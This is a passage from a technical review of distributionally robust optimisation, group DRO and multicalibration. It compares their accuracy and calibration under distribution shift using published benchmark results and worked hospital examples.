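The model's probabilities are useless in this limit, whichever method produced it. The score of nearly every patient, including new ones, goes to plus or minus infinity, so the predicted probabilities go to 0% or 100%. These predictions are very poorly calibrated if outcomes are at all random.

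### What regularisation has to do

Regularisation can break the equivalence. Zhai and colleagues add a penalty of μ/2 times the squared distance between the coefficients and their starting values. If training minimises half the weighted squared error plus this penalty, the prediction for the new child above changes as shown in the table.

| Penalty μ | Equal weights | 90% on the child who returned | 90% on the child who did not |
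|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.01 | 33% | 34% | 31% |
| 1 | 20% | 30% | 6% |

The weights affect the model only when the penalty is strong enough to worsen the fit. With μ = 1 and equal weights, the model predicts 47% instead of 100% for the child who did return.

Zhai and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable for wide networks. If the training loss still falls below ε, the regularised predictions differ from those of unregularised ERM by at most order √ε. The guarantee for log loss is much weaker. It covers only yes-or-no decisions on cases further from the max-margin boundary than a threshold proportional to 1/√(−log 2ε). Cutting ε from 1% to 0.01% lowers this threshold by only about a third, so a regularised classifier can differ from ERM on many borderline cases even if it fits the training data very well.

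None of this applies to a model that cannot fit its training data. The readmission score uses only a few predictors, so many children with identical inputs had different outcomes. Its loss therefore cannot come near zero, and the weights affect which model training produces. For large networks, calibration is a separate reason not to fit noisy outcomes perfectly, since a model that does so predicts 0% or 100% for every patient in the training data.

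### Group DRO with strong regularisation

Sagawa and colleagues had already reported both the problem and a remedy in 2020. They fine-tuned two standard networks of the time, ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text, on three datasets in which a misleading feature usually goes along with the right answer:

- Waterbirds has 4,795 training photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds. Of the waterbirds, 95% appear on water, and only 56 appear on land.
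- CelebA, the blond-hair task, has 162,770 training photographs, of which only 1,387 show blond men.
- MultiNLI has 206,175 pairs of sentences. The model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" usually occur in contradictions, and only 1,521 pairs combine such a word with an implication.

The groups are the combinations of answer and misleading feature. The table gives test accuracy in the worst group, in per cent.

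| Training | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | ERM | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
| Standard | Group DRO | 76.9 | 41.1 | 66.4 |
| Strong penalty | ERM | 21.3 | 37.8 | – |
| Strong penalty | Group DRO | 84.6 | 86.7 | – |
| Early stopping | ERM | 6.7 | 25.0 | 66.0 |
| Early stopping | Group DRO | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 |

With standard training, both methods classified at least 99% of the training cases correctly in every group, and their accuracy on the worst test group was about equally poor on CelebA and MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, group DRO was 17 points more accurate on the worst test group, even though both models had a training accuracy of 100%. Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as similar here, but the gap looks too large for chance. The theoretical equivalence is evidently not exact for a real network after finite training.

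The strong penalty was 10,000 times the usual one for Waterbirds and 1,000 times for CelebA. It did not help on MultiNLI. Early stopping meant one pass through the images instead of 300 for Waterbirds or 50 for CelebA. With either change, the models could no longer fit all the training data, and ERM fit the rare groups poorly. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, ERM classified only 35.7% of the worst training group correctly, whereas group DRO classified 97.5% correctly. Average test accuracy was between 0.7 and 4.1 points lower under group DRO than under standard ERM.

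The comparison in the table favours group DRO, because regularisation made ERM worse on the image datasets. Sagawa and colleagues also ran a fairer test, choosing each method's penalty and stopping time to maximise worst-group accuracy on a validation set. They included a version of ERM that samples every group equally often.

| Worst-group accuracy, % | ERM | Equal group weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
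| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

On the image datasets, fixed weights achieve most of the improvement, and DRO adds three to six points. On MultiNLI, equal weights slightly reduce performance on the worst group, and only group DRO helps. This fits the theory that DRO, where it works, mainly finds better weights than an analyst would guess.

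Part of the gain on the images comes from a correction for small groups. Even with a strong penalty, accuracy in the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point in the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n_g to the loss of a group with n_g training cases, so that training prioritises small groups. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 and 0.03 for a group of 3,500. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, the worst group gained about one point.

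The groups need not be exactly right. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced sex with whether the person was wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant features, which made 64 groups. Accuracy in the worst of the four original groups was 78.9%, below the 86.7% with the correct groups but far above the 37.8% with ERM.

These results do not contradict Zhai and colleagues, whose theory assumes that training continues until the loss is almost zero. But Zhai and colleagues object that the gains from early stopping have mostly not carried over to realistic applications. The results are also all accuracies, so they do not show whether regularised group DRO gives better probabilities.

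### Leaving out a group

Group DRO may do worse than ERM if the analyst has the wrong groups. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) consider a population of several groups, one of which the analyst does not know about. They prove that, for at least one group, omitting it means that either the ERM model already solves the group DRO problem over the remaining groups, or some solution to that problem has a higher loss than ERM on the omitted group.

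The main case of the proof starts with a group DRO model, trained on all the groups, that differs from the ERM model. ERM has the lowest average loss, so the DRO model must be worse than ERM in at least one group. The next step is to leave that group out. If the lowest worst-case loss stays the same, the old DRO model is still a solution, and it is worse than ERM in the omitted group. If the lowest worst-case loss falls, the new model must do at least as badly in the omitted group as the old one did, because otherwise it would have been a better solution for all the groups together.

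For the two hospitals with rates of 0.1 and 0.7, the loss at the first is 0.18 under ERM and 0.25 under group DRO with both hospitals. If the analyst leaves out the first hospital, group DRO predicts 0.7, and the loss at the first hospital rises to 0.45. Leaving out a third hospital with a rate of 0.3 would not have changed the solution, because group DRO's prediction of 0.5 is already the best prediction for a mixture of the other two. In the convex case, omitting a group matters only if every worst-case mixture includes it.

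Gourabathina and colleagues also simulated data in which a feature that predicts the outcome in the known groups predicts the opposite outcome in the unknown one. Across 12 settings, accuracy in the unknown group was 6 to 40 percentage points lower with group DRO than with ERM. With one known group and an unknown group a fifth as large, accuracy in the unknown group was 49% with group DRO and 85% with ERM. They designed the simulation to produce this failure, and their version of group DRO gave the unknown cases no weight. In practice, an overlooked group would often be part of a known one and would keep some influence on the model.

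### Conditions for a difference

DRO can return a substantially different model from ERM only if the following conditions hold:

- The ERM model is not already the best one for a worst-case population in the set. With covariate shift alone and a sufficiently flexible model, it is.
- The training loss stays well above zero, because the outcomes are noisy, the model is small, or regularisation or early stopping prevents a perfect fit. A loss that falls slowly enough can take the place of this condition in classification.
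- If only the number of errors matters, the uncertainty set ties the weights of different cases together, as group DRO does. Without such groups, a divergence ball can change the probabilities, but the best classifier stays the same.

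## Where worst-case training beats ordinary training and where it does not

*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) provides the newest comparison on real data. It tests 30 existing methods and one of its own on five datasets, covering incomes, bank marketing, credit card defaults, online shopping and taxi rides, and on census data about incomes in three US states. Each task is a yes-or-no question, such as whether a visit to a shopping site ends in a purchase.

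Their scores are based on accuracy within groups defined by an attribute and the outcome. If the attribute is weekend versus weekday, the four groups are weekend visits with and without a purchase, and weekday visits with and without one. The worst-group score is the accuracy in the least accurate of the four groups, averaged over several attributes. The mean score weights the four groups equally, so it differs from the overall share of correct answers. About 85% of visits end without a purchase, so a model that always answers "no" is right about 85% of the time, but its mean score is 50% and its worst-group score is zero.

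The table compares ordinary training with three forms of DRO that use no group labels. In the last column, the model is trained on data from one state and tested on cases from another.

| Method | Mean score, five datasets | Worst group, five datasets | Worst group, census, same state | Worst group, census, new state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, neural network | 72.1 | 44.7 | 63.7 | 62.6 |
| ERM, boosted trees (XGBoost) | **72.9** | 46.0 | 66.1 | **64.3** |
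| CVaR | 69.1 | 45.6 | **66.4** | 60.9 |
| Chi-square ball | 70.0 | **47.8** | 65.0 | 60.9 |
| Kullback–Leibler ball | 69.0 | 43.2 | 65.0 | 61.2 |

On the five datasets, DRO with a chi-square ball scored three points higher than the ERM network on the worst group, and DRO with a Kullback–Leibler ball scored slightly lower. All three forms of DRO had mean scores two to three points below the ERM network's. Boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees and were trained in the ordinary way, did better than two of the three forms on the worst group and better than all three on the mean score. In a new state, where protection against a shift should matter most, all three forms of DRO did worse than the ERM network.

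The small differences are uncertain. Kim and colleagues did their own runs of ERM and the trees but copied the DRO scores from a 2025 paper that used the same datasets. The scores also vary between runs. For the Kullback–Leibler ball on the taxi data, the standard deviation over three runs was 24 points.

A second test avoids these problems because only the radius changes. It uses TabPFN, a large network pretrained on synthetic tables. TabPFN takes the labelled training cases and a new case as input and gives each training case a weight. The weights sum to 1, and the predicted probability is the total weight of the positive cases. Kim and colleagues retrained a small part of the network that affects these weights, using chi-square balls of different radii, where a radius of zero is ERM.

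| Radius | Worst group, five datasets | Worst group, census |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | **47.3** | **65.3** |
| 0.44 | 47.2 | 63.3 |
| 2.25 | 37.8 | 59.4 |
| 16 | 37.2 | 59.6 |
| 81 | 37.1 | 60.1 |

No radius improved on ERM. This fits Hu and colleagues' result that a divergence ball moves a flexible model's predictions towards 50% without changing its yes-or-no answers. At the larger radii, many predictions are probably so close to 50% that small errors can change the answer. All the radii in this test are large, since 0.125 was enough to double the outcome rate in the single-number example. A smaller radius might do no harm, but the theory gives no reason to expect it to raise accuracy.

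### Group DRO with true and estimated groups

Group DRO gave very different results. The next table compares it with ordinary training on the same kind of model. "True groups" means the method had access to the attributes used in the evaluation, and "estimated groups" means it had to find groups itself. TabICL is a pretrained network of the same type as TabPFN.

| Model and method | Groups | Mean score, five datasets | Worst group, five datasets | Worst group, census, same state | Worst group, census, new state |
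|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, ERM | none | 72.1 | 44.7 | 63.7 | 62.6 |
| Neural network, group DRO | true | 76.5 | 71.8 | **78.0** | 76.0 |
| TabPFN, unchanged | none | 73.8 | 47.9 | 66.8 | 64.2 |
| TabPFN, group DRO | estimated | 79.3 | 72.6 | 71.1 | 68.3 |
| TabPFN, group DRO | true | 79.3 | **73.7** | 77.2 | **76.9** |
| TabICL, unchanged | none | 73.6 | 47.5 | 66.8 | 64.5 |
| TabICL, balanced examples | true | **80.1** | 72.0 | 76.1 | 76.2 |

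With true groups, group DRO raised the network's worst-group score on the five datasets by 27 points. Kim and colleagues' method comes close with estimated groups. Within each outcome class, it clusters training cases that TabPFN represents similarly and treats each cluster as a group. It then uses group DRO to train only 8,320 of the network's 53 million parameters. A second version builds its uncertainty set from TabPFN's predictions when given different subsets of the training data. It scored 69.3 on the five datasets and 71.9 in new states, where it did best among the methods that don't use true groups.

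Group DRO can lower the worst-group score when the groups are poorly estimated. When the training and test cases both came from Massachusetts, the unchanged TabPFN had a worst-group score of 77.0. Group DRO lowered it to 70.9 with estimated groups but raised it to 79.3 with the true ones. Using more clusters also lowered the worst-group score on the five datasets, from 72.6 with two clusters per outcome class to 61.4 with eight, although it hardly changed on the census data. Kim and colleagues chose the number of clusters by measuring how well separated they were, which requires no group labels.

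In the last row of the table, TabICL received a selection of training cases in which the groups were balanced, with no worst-case objective and no retraining. Its worst-group score on the five datasets rose from 47.5 to 72.0. This is not an exact comparison with group DRO because the models differ, but it suggests that on these datasets, as on the photographs in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, most of the benefit comes from giving the groups more equal weight.

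### What a low worst-group score means

Even the best possible model for the training population can have a low worst-group score. We can check this in a simulation by Kim and colleagues, in which half of all cases are positive. A hidden yes-or-no attribute agrees with the outcome in 90% of the training cases but in only half of the test cases. The first input reveals the attribute fairly reliably. The second depends only on the outcome, with a mean of 0.5 for positive cases, a mean of −0.5 for negative ones, and a standard deviation of 0.6. On the test data, TabPFN was right for about 31% of the worst group and had a mean score of about 66%.

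Suppose for simplicity that the first input reveals the attribute perfectly. In the training population, the attribute then gives odds of 9 to 1 that the outcome agrees with it. A value of x₂ for the second input multiplies the odds of a positive outcome by exp(x₂/0.36). For a positive case whose attribute points to "no", the best predictor therefore answers "yes" only if

exp(x₂/0.36) > 9, or x₂ > 0.79.

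Only 31% of these cases have such a high value. Among positive cases whose attribute points to "yes", the threshold is −0.79, and 98% exceed it. The mean score is therefore 65%. TabPFN's scores almost exactly match those of a model that knows the true probabilities in the training population, so nothing was wrong with how it learned.

A predictor that ignores the first input and answers "yes" whenever x₂ is positive is right for 80% of every group, and so for 80% of the training population, where the best predictor is right for 92%. By symmetry, the least favourable mixture gives the four groups equal weight, so group DRO with a flexible model should learn this predictor. Its predicted odds, exp(x₂/0.36), are calibrated in both populations, because half the cases are positive in each and x₂ has the same relationship with the outcome. DRO succeeds here because it does much better on the worst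 group and stays calibrated, although it loses some refinement in the training population.

In the real datasets, however, positive and negative outcomes are not equally common, and every group contains only one outcome. Weighting the groups equally therefore also changes the outcome rate. For the shopping data, the rate rises from 15% to 50%, which multiplies the odds by 85/15, or about 5.7. A visit with a 20% chance of ending in a purchase gets a predicted probability of 59%. The predicted outcome changes from "no purchase" to "purchase", which raises accuracy for visits with a purchase, but the predicted probability is almost three times the correct value for the population that supplied the data.

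Someone who wants those answers could keep the ordinary model and say "yes" whenever it predicts more than 15%. The decisions would change in the same way, and the probabilities would remain usable for people who weigh false positives and false negatives differently. None of the 30 existing methods in the comparison does this, so it is unclear how much of TabPFN's 25-point gain a different threshold would have achieved. The closest baseline retrained all of TabPFN with rarer outcomes weighted more heavily, and its worst-group score was 48.4, compared with 48.0 without the weights. That is evidence against the gain being mainly a threshold effect, unless the very small training steps left the model near its starting point. TabICL's large gain from balanced examples supports the threshold explanation. The study reports no measure of calibration that could settle the question.

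### Shifts between places and years

A balanced set of groups is still a mixture of cases in the training data, and new populations can differ in other ways. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) built the WhyShift benchmark from five tabular datasets on incomes, public health insurance, moving house, road accidents and taxi rides. They compared 22 methods, including boosted trees, neural networks and several forms of DRO, with 200 settings per method.

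They also measured how much of each fall in performance came from conditional shift. A direct comparison fails if the two populations have different inputs, so they use a shared population that favours inputs common in both. If p(x) and q(x) are the shares of cases with inputs x in the source and the target, the share in this population is proportional to

p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

The model's loss is then compared before and after each of three steps. The first step changes the inputs from the source's mix to the shared mix, the second replaces the source's outcome probabilities with the target's, and the third changes the inputs from the shared mix to the target's mix. The change in loss at the second step is the part due to conditional shift.

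In the earlier example, the risks for younger and older patients are 20% and 40% at hospital A, and 10% and 50% at hospital B. Half the patients at A are young, compared with a tenth at B and 21% in the shared population. The expected squared error of A's model is 0.200 at A, 0.224 after the first step, 0.227 after the second and 0.244 at B. Conditional shift accounts for only 8% of the increase, even though it puts every prediction off by ten percentage points, because younger patients become easier to predict and older ones harder, and the two effects nearly cancel. This method measures the effect on the average loss, so it can understate a shift that matters a great deal for calibration.

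Even so, conditional shift accounted for more than half of the fall in 87% of the 169 source-target pairs in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. The table shows eight of the shifts that Liu and colleagues examined. The shares are for boosted trees, and the last column gives R², the proportion of the variation in target accuracy, across all methods and settings, that source accuracy explains.

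| Task and shift | Fall in accuracy, points | Share due to conditional shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |
| Health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Road accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Income, California to South Dakota | 9.9 | 65% | 0.50 |
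| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Taxi rides, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |

Liu and colleagues created the first shift artificially, by choosing which Californians to include, because they found hardly any natural shifts in which the mix of inputs was the main cause.

The last column matters when choosing a radius. When the mix of inputs causes most of the fall, the settings that work best in the source also tend to work best in the target. When conditional shift causes most of it, the relationship is much weaker, and for road accidents it almost disappears. An analyst who tunes DRO on held-out source data is then choosing settings almost at random for the target. In the simulations of Li and colleagues, by contrast, the analyst knew either the distance or the direction of the shift.

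No method did best on every shift, and the results of DRO depended heavily on its settings. Boosted trees were competitive, though they also lost a lot of accuracy on the target data. Methods designed for rare outcomes or for fairness between groups performed about as well as the boosted trees they were based on.

*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Liu et al., 2026) is an enlarged version of the study, with 8 datasets, 172 source-target pairs, 45 methods and 90,000 combinations of method and settings. Robust methods again did no better than ordinary ones. Model class (for example, trees or a neural network) and tuning affected performance more than the uncertainty set or radius, which are the subject of most of the theory in the earlier sections.

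Older benchmarks may have made robustness look easier than it is. Liu and colleagues took several popular datasets, including Adult and COMPAS, trained a model on the largest demographic group and tested it on the smallest. Its error rate was only slightly higher than the best model's for the smallest group. The relationship between inputs and outcome was therefore nearly the same in both groups, so a method that does well on these datasets may never have been tested on a serious conditional shift.

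*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) found equally little benefit from DRO. On a task about unemployment, accuracy in the target was 96.1% for DRO, 95.8% for group DRO, 96.0% for an ordinary neural network and 96.2% for boosted trees. Group DRO with the two outcomes as its groups did worse, at 92.6%. The change in outcome rate described above would explain this, since it helps the rarer outcome but lowers overall accuracy. On a task about sepsis, nearly all methods had the same accuracy in the target, 92.5%. Perhaps they all predicted "no sepsis" for almost everyone, in which case accuracy cannot distinguish between them.

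### A missing variable or a few labelled cases

If the relationship between inputs and outcome has changed because of something the data do not record, recording it can help more than any training method. In the WhyShift income task, a model trained in California was right for 81.7% of people there and 71.4% in Puerto Rico. When Liu and colleagues added how well a person speaks English as an input, accuracy in Puerto Rico rose to 79.7% and the gap shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. They present this as an illustration rather than a rigorous analysis. They also had data from Puerto Rico to study. An analyst would not have such data for an unsampled population, but someone who knows the place might suggest the same variable.

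A few labelled cases from the target population can help too. In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested 22 methods, five of them forms of DRO, on 7,650 shifts between US states. They chose the methods' settings using 32 labelled cases from the target state, an advantage DRO would lack in a population that had not been sampled.

It was still not the best method. Zeng and colleagues turned each census record into a short text, used a language model to convert the text into a list of numbers, and trained a small neural network on those numbers. Among the shifts where the best method led by more than one percentage point, this network was best in 85% for income, 78% for moving house and 45% for health insurance. The methods that used the original table, including DRO and boosted trees, together accounted for the rest. The text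 probably helps because the language model has learned general facts about things such as occupations and places, which can partly replace missing variables.

Training the network further on another 32 labelled cases raised these shares to 86%, 86% and 56%. For health insurance, the extra training improved performance by 1.2 points on average and by 5.4 points in the 500 hardest shifts. Zeng and colleagues also found that, with 64 labelled cases, using half to choose the settings and half for further training worked better on two of the three tasks than using all 64 to choose the settings.

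However, 32 cases are too few to establish that a model is calibrated. If the outcome rate is 30%, the 95% margin of error on the rate alone is about 16 percentage points. The improvement in these experiments is in classification.

### Which differences explain the gains

Some comparisons in Kim and colleagues' results change roughly one thing at a time. Adding a divergence ball or CVaR to the neural network changed the worst-group score on the five datasets by −1 to +3 points. Replacing the network with boosted trees or TabPFN, without DRO, added 1 to 3 points. Training the network with group DRO and the true groups added 27 points. Information about the groups clearly mattered most here, and the estimated groups gave nearly the same gain on the five datasets because they too separated the cases by outcome.

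Some of the 27 points come from unequal tuning. The group DRO network was tuned over three strengths of regularisation, and its setting and checkpoint were chosen for the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. The ERM network had fixed settings and no regularisation, and its checkpoint was chosen for the highest overall accuracy. The boosted trees were chosen for the lowest validation log loss, which is a sensible target for predicted probabilities but not for the worst group. The comparison between the adapted and ordinary versions of TabPFN has the same weakness, because both the objective and the selection rule changed.

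Unequal tuning probably does not explain most of the gain. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO still did much better than ERM on photographs when they tuned ERM for worst-group accuracy. The lack of a comparison with a different decision threshold seems more serious, because that comparison could change the conclusion for anyone who needs probabilities.

Access to target data does not explain the gains either. In the census tests, group DRO had no data from the new states and still led the ERM network by 13 points on the worst group. But the shifts were mild, as the unchanged TabPFN had a mean score of 79.6 within the same state and 78.2 in a new one. The tests also measured performance on groups that group DRO had used in training. A hospital that wants good predictions for its own patients as a whole is closer to the setting of TableShift, where group DRO brought no gain.

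Group labels therefore help when only the proportions of the groups change. The uncertainty set of group DRO excludes changes within the groups, and neither WhyShift nor TableShift gives a reason to expect an improvement under such changes. Divergence balls can include them, but did not help in these tests either.

*Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts*, a commentary for business researchers, recommends DRO for predictions in populations unseen during training, using customer churn as its example. An analyst should first check whether known groups account for most of the differences between earlier populations. For the readmission score, the patient classes did not, so group DRO over those classes would have left most of the gap between hospitals. A variable recording whether another children's hospital was nearby might have reduced that gap.

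## Methods that aim at calibration directly

DRO minimises a loss, so calibration in the target population is at best a by-product. Methods that make calibration the goal differ mainly in what they require from that population, which ranges from nothing to a sample of its outcomes.

### Calibration in many groups at once

A model can be calibrated across a whole population but miscalibrated in every group within it. In the disease example, where 20% of younger people and 40% of older people are ill, predicting 30% for everyone is calibrated overall but off by ten percentage points in each age group. If the target population has a higher proportion of older people than the source, the prediction is not calibrated there.

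Multicalibration rules out such predictions. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced it in 2018 as a fairness condition, so that a score would be as reliable for small demographic groups as for everyone else. The analyst chooses a collection of functions c(x), and the model f must satisfy

E[c(X)(Y − f(X)) | f(X)] = 0

for every c in the collection. If c is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, this means that the model is calibrated within the group. Groups may overlap, and c may also take other values, in which case it describes a reweighted population. Without "given f(X)", the condition reduces to multiaccuracy.

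In *HappyMap*, Deng, Dwork and Zhang (2023) give a general version of the usual training procedure. For squared error, it starts from any model and repeats two steps:

1. Search the collection for a function c with E[c(X)(Y − f(X))] above a tolerance α. If there is none, stop.
2. Replace f(x) with f(x) + ηc(x), and move any prediction below 0 or above 1 back to that limit.

The collection contains −c for every function c in it, so the search finds predictions that are too high as well as too low. To obtain calibration at each prediction level, the analyst adds functions that are zero outside a given range of predictions.

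The procedure must end because every update lowers the expected squared error by at least a fixed amount. An update changes the error by −2ηE[c(X)(Y − f(X))] + η²E[c(X)²]. If E[c(X)²] is at most B, a step size of η = α/B lowers the error by at least α²/B. The error starts at no more than 1 and cannot fall below 0, so there are at most B/α² updates. In the disease example, a model that starts at 30% for everyone ends near 20% and 40%, and its squared error falls from 0.21 to about 0.20.

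### Why multicalibration survives covariate shift

Let w(x) be the share of cases with inputs x in the target, divided by their share in the source. Under covariate shift,

E_T[Y − f(X)] = E_S[w(X)(Y − f(X))],

because both sides average the same errors over the target's mix of inputs. If w is in the collection, the right-hand side is at most α in size. The model's average prediction is therefore within α of the outcome rate in a population that contributed no data. If the collection also contains w restricted to each range of predictions, the same equation gives approximate calibration within each range.

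Usually the collection contains only an approximation c of w. Since Y − f(X) lies between −1 and 1, the approximation adds at most E_S|w(X) − c(X)| to the error.

*Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern and colleagues, 2022) compares this approach with propensity score reweighting, a standard way to estimate an average in a target population. Propensity score reweighting uses unlabelled target cases to model how likely a case with given inputs is to come from the target, then reweights the labelled source cases accordingly. The paper proves that one multicalibrated model can do nearly as well in every target as a propensity model fitted to that target. The model must be multicalibrated over a collection that contains the reweightings such propensity models can produce, and the guarantee loosens if none of the propensity models fits the actual shift well.

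The guarantee is also looser for small groups. Ye and Li (2026) show in *Multicalibration Boosting* that the tolerance for a target that matches a group is α divided by the group's share of the source. With α = 0.001, the average prediction is within 0.2 percentage points of the average outcome if the group makes up half of the source, but only within 10 points if it makes up 1%.

The collection plays the same role as DRO's uncertainty set, but enlarging it does not make the predictions more cautious. The true probabilities satisfy the condition for every function of the inputs, so meeting it for one group does not prevent meeting it for another, and there is no worst group to prepare for. However, Ye and Li's bound on the necessary sample size grows with the collection's complexity, and halving the tolerance takes about four times as many cases.

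### Death rates in two surveys

Kim and colleagues tested the method by predicting whether US adults would die within 15 years. The source was a health survey of 20,050 people, and the target was another survey of 19,738 people with a different mix of ages and ethnic groups. The death rate was 27.7% in the source and 17.6% in the target. They trained a random forest on the source, then multicalibrated it, using ridge regression (a penalised linear regression) to find patterns in the forest's errors. The table shows the error in the estimated death rate, in percentage points.

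| Target group | Source death rate | Propensity reweighting | Random forest | Multicalibrated forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10.10 | 2.37 | 1.11 | **0.52** |
| Women | 8.63 | 3.99 | 2.43 | **0.90** |
| Aged 18–24 | 1.57 | **−0.39** | 6.03 | 1.76 |
| Aged 65–69 | 3.09 | −5.23 | −3.52 | **−1.99** |
| Aged 75 and over | 4.22 | 2.85 | **0.51** | 2.19 |
| White | 18.55 | 0.75 | 1.03 | **0.69** |
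| Hispanic | 8.20 | **0.48** | 2.91 | 1.55 |

Multicalibration reduced the forest's error in 11 of the 12 groups that Kim and colleagues examined. It also beat reweighting in seven of the 12, even though the reweighting used a separate propensity model for each group. Some errors were still large compared with the death rate. Of people aged 18 to 24, 2.2% died, but the multicalibrated forest predicted 4.0%.

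These figures are errors in average death rates, so they do not show whether people with a predicted risk of 30% died at that rate. Both surveys also covered the same country at about the same time, which makes a serious conditional shift unlikely.

In a second test with a stronger shift, Kim and colleagues estimated voter turnout from 31,319 online interviews, and artificially exaggerated the differences between these respondents and those in high-quality surveys. Multicalibration with ridge regression kept the error low. Multicalibration with decision trees kept it low when a decision tree had generated the shift, but the error was considerable when logistic regression had generated it. An analyst therefore still has to guess the form of the shift, though not its direction.

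### Where the boosting procedure ends

Ye and Li work out what the procedure converges to with unlimited data. For squared error, the limit is the most accurate model that can be made by adding functions from the collection to the starting model. This model is multicalibrated for all sums of those functions, not just for each function alone. If the collection is a few fixed groups, the sums add little, but sums of small decision trees can approximate very complicated reweightings.

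They also show that the procedure can need far fewer updates than the bound of B/α². If each search finds a violation at least a fixed fraction as large as the worst one, the number of updates grows only with the logarithm of 1/α.

In theory, multicalibration improves accuracy along with calibration. But when data were limited in Ye and Li's simulations, dividing the cases into more groups and finer ranges of predictions improved calibration but could slightly raise the squared error on new data, especially when many of the resulting cells were small. Too many updates also fitted noise, so the analyst has to stop early. Cross-validation worked well for choosing when to stop.

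The functions used in the search mattered more than the number of ranges. For complicated covariate shifts, decision trees reduced the errors far more than constant or linear corrections. But multicalibration hardly helped when neither the model nor the search had access to the variables that defined the groups, so a missing variable is as much of a problem here as it was for DRO.

### Reweightings that depend on the outcome

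*Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to conditional shift. It uses functions h(x, y) that depend on the outcome as well as the inputs, so they can describe any reweighting of the source. The transfer equation still holds with h in place of w. A model that satisfies the condition for several targets' reweightings is therefore calibrated in all of those targets.

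However, such a model may not exist. Wu and colleagues give the example h(x, y) = y. Together with ordinary calibration, this function requires that the outcome not vary among cases with the same prediction, so only a model that predicts every outcome with certainty qualifies. A divergence ball around the joint distribution causes the same problem at any positive radius, because it contains populations in which positive outcomes are slightly more common at every level of prediction.

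A smaller collection of reweightings can work. Hospitals A and B have different risks in each age group, but the average risk at both is 30%. Multicalibration for the reweightings that lead to these two hospitals returns 30% for everyone. Group DRO did not select this uniform prediction because its worst-case loss is slightly higher. Wu and colleagues prove that models multicalibrated in this way generally rely on information whose relationship with the outcome is the same in every population.

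Their algorithm repeatedly corrects the model's predictions by regression on the chosen reweightings, then trains the model on the corrected values. When the populations have no labels, it gives extra weight to cases with large errors, much as DRO does. In a test on personal incomes in new occupations, its root mean squared error was 0.428, compared with 0.481 for group DRO and 0.487 for ERM. A model trained on the target itself reached 0.332. In a test on ships' power consumption, the error was 1.61, compared with 1.69 for both CVaR and a chi-square ball, but the standard errors were about 0.2.

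Both outcomes were numerical and the tests measured prediction error, so the tests provide only indirect evidence about calibrated probabilities. In the second test, versions of the model that did better on source data also did better in the target, which is encouraging for tuning. This was not true of ERM.

### Minimax probabilities for known target inputs

A hospital may have records of its patients but no outcomes yet. Liu and Ziebart (2014) derived a form of DRO for this case, and *Distributionally Robust Learning for Uncertainty Calibration under Domain Shift* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) adapted it to neural networks. The method assumes covariate shift. The opponent chooses the outcome probability for every kind of patient, but these probabilities must reproduce certain averages in the source, such as the overall outcome rate. The model is trained to minimise the worst-case log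 loss over the target's inputs.

As in other forms of DRO, the solution is the allowed set of probabilities with the highest entropy, here averaged over the target. Let φ(x) be the quantities whose averages must match, θ their multipliers, and p_S(x) and p_T(x) the shares of cases with inputs x in the source and the target. For a yes-or-no outcome, setting the derivative with respect to f(x) to zero gives

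log odds of f(x) = (p_S(x) / p_T(x)) × θ·φ(x).

The ratio measures how well the source covers each kind of patient. If θ·φ(x) corresponds to a risk of 20%, the method predicts 20% for a ratio of 1, 33% for a ratio of 1/2, 47% for a ratio of 1/10, and 50% for patients who never occur in the source. For a ratio of 2, it predicts 6%, so it also makes predictions more extreme where source data are plentiful.

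The matched averages limit this effect. If they include the number of ill people in each age group, the predictions in the disease example are 20% for younger people and 40% for older people, whatever the mix of ages in the target. If they include only the overall rate of 30%, and 90% of the target is older, the predictions are about 15% and 45%. The prediction for older people moves towards 50% because they make up a smaller share of the source than of the target, and the prediction for younger people has to fall to keep the source average at 30%.

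The analyst can train this model without outcomes from the target, because p_T(x) cancels out of the part of the log loss that involves outcomes. The solution is therefore an equaliser, with the same expected loss whatever the opponent chooses, but this does not guarantee calibration.

Wang and colleagues estimate the ratio with a second network that learns to distinguish source images from target images. On VisDA, where a network learns from synthetic images and is tested on recognising objects in photographs, expected calibration error was 9.58% for ordinary training and 2.15% for their method. They also trained networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and tested them on a newer version, ImageNetV2. For the images that people were least likely to match to the correct label, the error fell from 26.9% to 1.3%.

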